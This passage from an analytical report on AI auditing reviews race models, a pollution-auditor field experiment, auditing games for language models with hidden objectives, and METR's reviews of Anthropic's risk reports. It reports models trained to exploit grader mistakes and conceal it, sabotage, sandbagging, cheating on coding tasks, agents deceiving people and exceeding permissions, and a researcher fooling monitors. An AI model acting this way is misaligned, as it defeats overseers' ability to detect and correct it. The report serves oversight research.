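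Inspections can also come too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence* introduces a "critical time", within which inspectors must detect a violation for an agreement to achieve its purpose. With a major release about every 110 days, three models could come out between one annual audit and the next.

The basic game assumes that inspectors are honest and that everyone agrees on what counts as skimping. Inspectors' honesty depends partly on how they are paid. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, warn against paying private regulators only for the violations they catch. The standard that inspectors enforce may also be too low. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and another that adapts it. The first company may provide only the legal minimum of safety, even when it would have provided more with no rule.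 A weak rule could then make the product less safe even if it were perfectly enforced.

### Racing when rivals can or cannot see each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

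A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill determines who wins, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ. But it also runs an extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(e × n), so more teams or more enmity means less safety. If that value is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

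If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take more risks. If they know everyone's, what matters is the leader's margin over the team in second place. A leader with a margin of Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to complete safety, so a close race is the most dangerous. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
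|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Both patterns have exceptions. Knowing every team's capability can lower the risk. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know everyone's. Adding teams can also lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, with e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

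In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when companies know how capable their rivals' AI systems are. This is a reason to keep capabilities secret, but an auditor can still confirm that a company followed its safety rules without revealing information that would make the race more dangerous.

The model also leaves out luck, since the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a number m, called decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the result approaches that of the 2013 model. The paper's main example has two highly hostile states and compares sharing information about capabilities with each state knowing only its own. Sharing makes the race riskier when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 in score gives a state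 a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives it 95%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The United States believed it was far behind the Soviet Union and built rapidly. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, however, it was openness that made the Americans hurry, because the public launch of Sputnik showed them that they were slightly behind. These examples do not test the model.

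Safety information can reveal capabilities. A company that warns the public that its model can break into common software also suggests to rivals that it has made progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found such a danger and a rival that decides whether to speed up. In a worked example, the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings. Ding then adds a confidential channel to the people who can defend against the danger, which gives two-thirds as much protection as a public warning. Laboratories with the most to lose start to use it, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. The reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large, but is still only 0.16 percentage points.

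This supports confidentiality only towards rivals. Ding recommends that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold confidential records of companies' evaluations, to reveal which findings the companies chose not to publish. In the model, a laboratory's public warnings reduce overall risk if its only reason for giving them is to prevent a shared accident, even though they sometimes encourage the rival to push ahead. If outside rewards for warnings are large, the warnings can increase overall risk instead.

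In all these models a rival gets at most one chance to respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. The further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If the delay in seeing this is long enough, both firms may race until disaster is certain.

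Faster detection does not always help. When firms are only moderately confident that their rival is rational, faster detection can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first makes sense again only if detection becomes even faster.

In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when capabilities get ahead of safety. The firms race if the danger is low, hold back out of self-interest if it is high, and may do either if it is in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

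Hidden capabilities make the race more dangerous in the later model, while knowledge of capabilities usually does so in the 2013 model. This is because rivals in the 2013 model can use the information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice in a single contest, whereas in the later model they can also use it to catch a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly. Embedded evaluators who report on unreleased AI systems would therefore help most when rivals have such an understanding, and could do harm when the race is a single contest.

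In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find, as earlier work did, that more competitors make the race faster and more dangerous. When there are enough firms, each keeps racing even though it expects winning to leave it worse off, because a rival's disaster would hurt it anyway. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), rivals in the model slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, which embedded evaluators might help it to do. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms are more likely to release products too early when their technologies are similar, but that they may also hold back to learn from a rival's release.

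Most of these models assume that safety knowledge grows independently of what developers do, so they can't show whether outside experts would speed up safety research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, lists two identical players and a fixed rate of safety learning among its limitations. Fudenberg and Koh do find that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain.

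All these models also assume that players calculate carefully, which real people may not do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. In a later, exploratory analysis, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Weaker evidence suggested that falling behind also made people less careful. Participants could see what their opponents had just done, which rival AI companies mostly cannot.

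## Experiments on auditors' honesty and on the access they need

The basic inspection game assumes that inspectors report what they find. Real auditors may have reasons not to, especially if the company they inspect also pays them. In 2009, four economists began a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to test how much such incentives affect auditors' reports. More recently, AI researchers have planted flaws in language models and had people or AI agents look for them with different kinds of access.

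### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure what comes out of its pipes and chimneys. The written rules were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

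*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a factory could buy an audit report for as little as $200–$300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system that differed from the old one in four ways:

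- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges came back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

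The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of these plants without warning their auditors, so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust in chimney smoke, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the reform changed how firms behaved rather than simply attracting more honest ones.

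Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the plants had a history of violations.

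The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants that submitted audits. More honest reports gave plants a reason to clean up because the regulator could act on them, but most outside evaluators of AI have no such regulator to act on their findings.

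### Why the trial cannot say which change mattered

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of central payment, random assignment and repeat measurements. Testing each part alone would have taken many more plants, and some parts might not have worked alone. A fixed fee from a central fund does little good if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor assigned at random might still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements.

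There is some evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the rechecks. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, and there was no similar jump at the other plants. Auditors in the old system also became more accurate after the engineers had recently rechecked one of their plants. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, so something else might have changed at the same time, and they call the evidence on rechecks tentative.

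Both sides of the argument about AI can sometimes use the trial, because the plants in the comparison group also had outside auditors. It compared two kinds of external audit and did not test plants checking themselves. Its results suggest that a legal requirement to hire an auditor, even with certificates and limits on repeat business, can produce reports that nobody believes. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable.

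Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. An engineer can repeat a dust measurement ten days later and compare it with a legal limit, but few claims about AI safety are as easy to recheck. AI companies can also influence evaluators without paying them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators need companies' goodwill to get access to future models, and may soften their findings to keep it. This pressure applies even to METR, which takes no payment from the companies. Changing who pays would not remove it, but taking away the company's choice of evaluator might. The paper lists several other ways to fund audits, including insurers, a levy on the industry and a pool run by a regulator, but recommends none of them because there is so little evidence about how well they work, the Gujarat trial being one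 of the few exceptions.

### Finding a model's hidden aim

Even an honest auditor needs enough access to find problems. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need white-box access and information about how the company built the model, in addition to query access. Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) called query access the minimum for an informative audit, but noted that it carries less risk than deeper access and shows how the system behaves in practice. The paper left open when auditors need more access.

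Researchers have since studied this with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a secret flaw and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's secret aim was to exploit the mistakes of a reward model, an automated grader that developers use in training, to get high scores. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents about 52 of these mistakes, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate or answers that end with a film recommendation. They then trained it to exploit many of the mistakes and to hide that it was doing so.

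Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that could examine its internals and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. The searches took time, and *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that some teams in games of this kind fail even after tens of researcher-hours.

This result supports Casper and colleagues, but four teams are too few to prove much. The teams may have differed in skill, and the successful ones had access to both the internals and the training data, so it is unclear which of the two they needed. The same people cannot play again because they now know the answer.

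AI agents can repeat the auditing game as often as researchers like, since each run starts with no memory of the last. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent found the model's hidden aim in 13% of attempts, rising to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success, as the human teams' results had suggested. However, Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

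In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a public copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They tested two techniques that get a model to write as someone other than the assistant, for example by predicting what the user will say next. These techniques had revealed something about the original model's aim in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, but they almost never worked on the copy once the researchers had trained it to resist questioning. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the copy that appeared whenever it exploited one of the grader's mistakes, but they were unsure whether this would have led an auditor to the aim.

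Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got further with the same copy using a newer tool, a small add-on trained to make a model describe habits it has picked up in training. Building it required the weights of the original model and hundreds of variants with known habits. With the add-on, the copy admitted to 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. It never mentioned that it was trying to please the grader, so an auditor would have learned a good deal about how the model behaved but not why.

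### Whether a look inside the model helps

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test than one model with one secret. It uses 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and each trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

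| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus one unusual way of prompting the model, such as writing the start of its answer | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best results came from tools that don't need access to the model's internals. On the easiest group of models, tools that use the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, these tools made the agent perform slightly worse. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. This is worrying because a dangerous model might also be good at hiding.

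These results test only part of Casper and colleagues' argument, though they seem to count against it. The agents did not get any company documents or the training data, which had helped in the earlier game. They also used their tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs in which they could have the model continue raw text, they never tried it. The honesty tool often made models report faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time following these up. A more skilled auditor might get more out of the same access. Query access also varies. The best tools had to get around the normal chat format, and a company can prevent this by offering auditors only the public product.

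The most useful tool depends on the hidden behaviour. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. In one version of this test, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a tool that picks out concepts in the model's internal activity, and in 15 with the best prompting tools. Another set gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools for examining the models' internals helped the agent find this. Having the model write messages as if it were a user worked in up to 15 of 16 runs, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Auditors don't know in advance what they are looking for, so they have reason to ask for several kinds of access.

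Better tools may also change the ranking. In Shenoy and colleagues' tests, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with their add-on, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best earlier tool for examining internals. However, the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for its best prompting tool, so the lead over query access may be very small.

Auditors who can retrain a model, even slightly, gain another kind of evidence. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Each had a well-behaved twin. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the models from their twins. The researchers then trained 5% of the parameters in each model and its twin on blatant examples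 of the bad behaviour. In all five pairs, the model that already had the behaviour learned it faster than its twin.

The method also worked on a publicly available model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. After limited training on examples of this, the model showed the behaviour 64% as strongly as after full training. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large earlier search had not found in the model. An auditor using this method has to suspect a particular behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. They suggest that companies could offer it through the retraining services that some already sell, which would let auditors use it without holding the weights.

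*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also found that auditors could not reliably spot deliberate underperformance.

### A company tests its own audit

Companies can use the same kind of game to check their internal audits. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues ran a shortened version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). Three had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were harmless. An AI agent first held about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results, and correctly identified which models were saboteurs and which were harmless.

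The agent's summary had flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended to sabotage Anthropic, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged its scores over thousands of conversations. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

This is good evidence that a company can catch an obvious problem quickly, and that a useful audit doesn't have to delay a release for months. But the saboteurs had no training in hiding from auditors, which made the test much easier than the AuditBench games. Catching them also depended on inside knowledge. The models did most of their damage in tasks that resembled real work at Anthropic, and Treutlein and colleagues say the saboteurs should be hard to tell from harmless models without examples of such work. An outside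 auditor who didn't know how the company uses its models internally might have tested them on the wrong tasks. No outside team took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether outsiders with the same information would have done as well.

### Auditors who rely on AI

Companies and outsiders increasingly use AI to run audits. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the measured rate of bad behaviour depended heavily on which model did the testing. When GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 each audited DeepSeek V4 Flash, they measured very different rates of compliance with harmful requests. The paper suggests trying several auditing models before settling on one. If companies can choose the model that audits them, they could shop for a lenient one, as the factories in Gujarat shopped for auditors.

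AI can also help non-experts find failures in AI systems. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 people to provoke failures in an AI shopping assistant, with and without AI help. The help raised the average success rate of their attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%. But participants often accepted the AI's judgement of what counted as a failure, and its draft of their report, with little change. Outside auditors who rely on the same AI may therefore make the same mistakes.

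### The missing comparison

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned AI releases to internal or external checks and compared how safe the releases were. Such a trial would be hard to run because there are few releases and serious failures are rare. In the earlier example, 2% of releases still have a serious flaw after internal testing, and an outside check would cut this to 0.8%. Researchers would need about 3,000 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Five companies that each released a major model every 110 days would take about 180 years to produce that many.

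In a more practical experiment, researchers would plant flaws in a set of models and give them all to a company's own team and to outside teams with different degrees of access. The researchers could then compare how many flaws each team found, how long it took and how many false alarms it raised. To test honesty as well, they could assign auditors to companies at random and have someone else repeat part of the work, as in Gujarat. The companies would have to agree to auditors they had not chosen, or a regulator would have to make them.

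## What outside evaluators found inside AI companies

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest substitute is the record of outsiders who have worked with companies' private information. The fullest record is METR's, and most of it comes from Anthropic. In its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, METR was bound by non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected its results to affect a release either, as METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Companies have since shown METR far more of their private information.

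### The first review of a risk report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low and asked METR to check the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the check in detail. A small METR team received the full draft on 20 August, including the passages Anthropic planned to withhold from the public, and finished its review on 28 October. The team also saw a review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team and could question staff in a shared chat channel.

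METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the models for writing down thoughts about deception or other misbehaviour. Companies monitor models partly by reading their reasoning, and a model penalised for revealing a bad plan may learn to stop writing such plans down. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR needed no special tools to prompt this correction, which Anthropic could have made by itself had it looked more closely.

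Because a checklist does little to catch a company that wants to lie, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers. By the time METR finished, it had done one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power went into Opus 4 compared with earlier models.

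METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems with Anthropic's report. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic had dealt with many of them. Anthropic checked METR's text before publication and changed nothing. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's team largely agreed with both reviews but chose to publish before settling every disagreement.

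A shorter list of problems means a better-argued report, but not necessarily a safer model. The clearest sign of a change in practice came after METR proposed that Anthropic avoid putting unnecessary pressure on its models' reasoning during training. Anthropic suggested steps towards this for future models.

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

On 11 February 2026 Anthropic gave METR its sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR could read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two main objections were that the model might have recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests and behaved well for that reason, and that Anthropic had offered little evidence of the limits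 of what the model could do on its own.

METR also found that Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks. This was probably more than twice as often as its predecessor, though METR did not compare the two rigorously. From Anthropic's private answers, METR learned of unpublished methodological flaws in Anthropic's test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments might have undetected flaws.

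Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR dropped two significant and six minor objections. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review but let it appear. METR made only one redaction, rewording a minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

The next review, which was less favorable to Anthropic, examined the company's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models could not automate research and development in any field to a dangerous degree. Most of Anthropic's tests for this ability had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

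METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several weaknesses in the survey. The most reassuring answer available was that this was unlikely, defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 employees had chosen it, the true chance could have been 1% or 49%. The survey's title and introduction also stated that Anthropic would use the answers to help decide whether the model had reached a certain danger level, which may have encouraged reassuring answers. Five people still gave more worrying answers at first, and Anthropic contacted only those five to ask what they had meant.

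Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no. Only 15 of the 16 had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

One answer out of 16 barely changes the result, but the survey was Anthropic's main evidence, and the mistake turned a near-unanimous result into a unanimous one. METR found the mistake because Anthropic had told it about the follow-up conversations, and no amount of testing the model would have revealed it. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement, so it published two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that took the expected corrections into account. Anthropic again had a veto, and this time there were no redactions.

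METR thought the report's evidence inadequate but still agreed with its conclusion, because METR had tested the model itself and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. METR had similarly written in March that it would have been less confident without several weeks of uneventful public use. Defenders of internal iteration can fairly cite this, since releasing the model produced some of the reassurance. But the method works only if a company is willing to find out after the release that it was wrong. The May review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

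### Four companies in one assessment

When METR reviews a company's risk report, the company has already chosen the main questions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR asked its own question, whether AI agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, with the reasoning visible, and private information about how they used and monitored their agents.

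METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its donors, the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of agents taking extreme steps to gain long-term power. It expected rogue deployments to become much harder to stop in the following months.

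The assessment also drew on the three-week exercise in which a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and attacked its monitoring systems. The researcher played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors can read a model's reasoning, and they could not see the researcher's notes and planning. If they had, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR therefore judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same. An outsider with only query access could not have tested this safeguard, and an insider might have been less keen to break it.

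The four companies had no right to approve the public report, though METR sent them a draft a week before publication. Each could, however, redact its private information, and METR disclosed redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. Each could also leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not have told anyone. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company started the process and left when it disliked the results.

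METR acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected both the exit clause it agreed to and how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases, it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

METR assessed whole companies over a fixed period, independently of any model release. It thinks this is a much more promising way to assess the risk of misaligned AI than checking one model at release. It planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

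### The estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled

METR's next large project examined a single company in more depth. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. It saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on staffing, computing power and AI use. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the company still gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

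METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It compared how quickly the models' scores rose before and after October 2025 on an index that combines many tests into one score, and found that they rose about 1.9 times as fast afterward. The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before |
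|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tests are. According to Brinsa, METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than its rivals do. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

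Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The private scores of unreleased models made a lasting change in pace more plausible.

METR also ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the acceleration and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. On that estimate, if the pace had exactly doubled with AI, it would have reached about 1.2 times the old pace without it. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

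Outsiders can roughly check whether these numbers fit together. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that better models come from both more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments, which also need computing power. In a simple model that weights the two equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten, close to the 12 that employees reported, because new ideas become harder to find. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. The agreement is some reassurance that employees' own work could be twelve times as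 fast while overall progress is twice as fast, but the calculation rests on assumptions that could easily be wrong.

### One report for the public and another for METR

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI.

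The public edition of Anthropic's August report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private edition, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private edition that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

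Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the uncertainty. A reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was safely below its threshold, while Anthropic privately thought it might be above. METR reviewed this part of the August report separately and published the review on 5 November, the same day as the study of acceleration. METR could make the comparison only because it had both the public and private versions.

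METR's estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold of 2, because its range of 1.3 to 3 extends well to either side. Cotra read the November study and thought the company had. In a securities filing the same week, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said it had done so. Anthropic based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The timing suggests that METR's work may have hastened the announcement, but the company was already close to making it.

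### What the redactions took away

Redactions had mattered little in METR's earlier work. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it left out details of its checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background to an interim report. Sato, who answered questions about the evaluation, said these omissions did not affect METR's conclusions. METR also thought that publishing the five missing passages about Opus 4.6 would have hurt Anthropic without telling the public much about the risk.

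In November Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Readers can still examine the index, but they can't see why METR thinks AI is the main cause of the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters a great deal for judging how dangerous the acceleration is, because a bottleneck could end it.

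Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace could help rivals do the same. It also suggests that the removed evidence was probably informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

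With this study, most readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is better if METR is more independent, but a second expert can't check METR's reasoning. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. The METR team did not fully agree, so another team might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

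The redactions don't show that Anthropic was hiding a worse result. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that few companies would have welcomed. But no third party decided whether each redaction was necessary.

More access will probably bring more redactions, because the evidence most useful for judging a company's progress is often also the most useful to its rivals. One response is to show the full text to more people who are bound to keep it secret. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should ask to see it, and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator could repeat METR's analysis in private and publish only whether it agreed.

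### Access like an employee's

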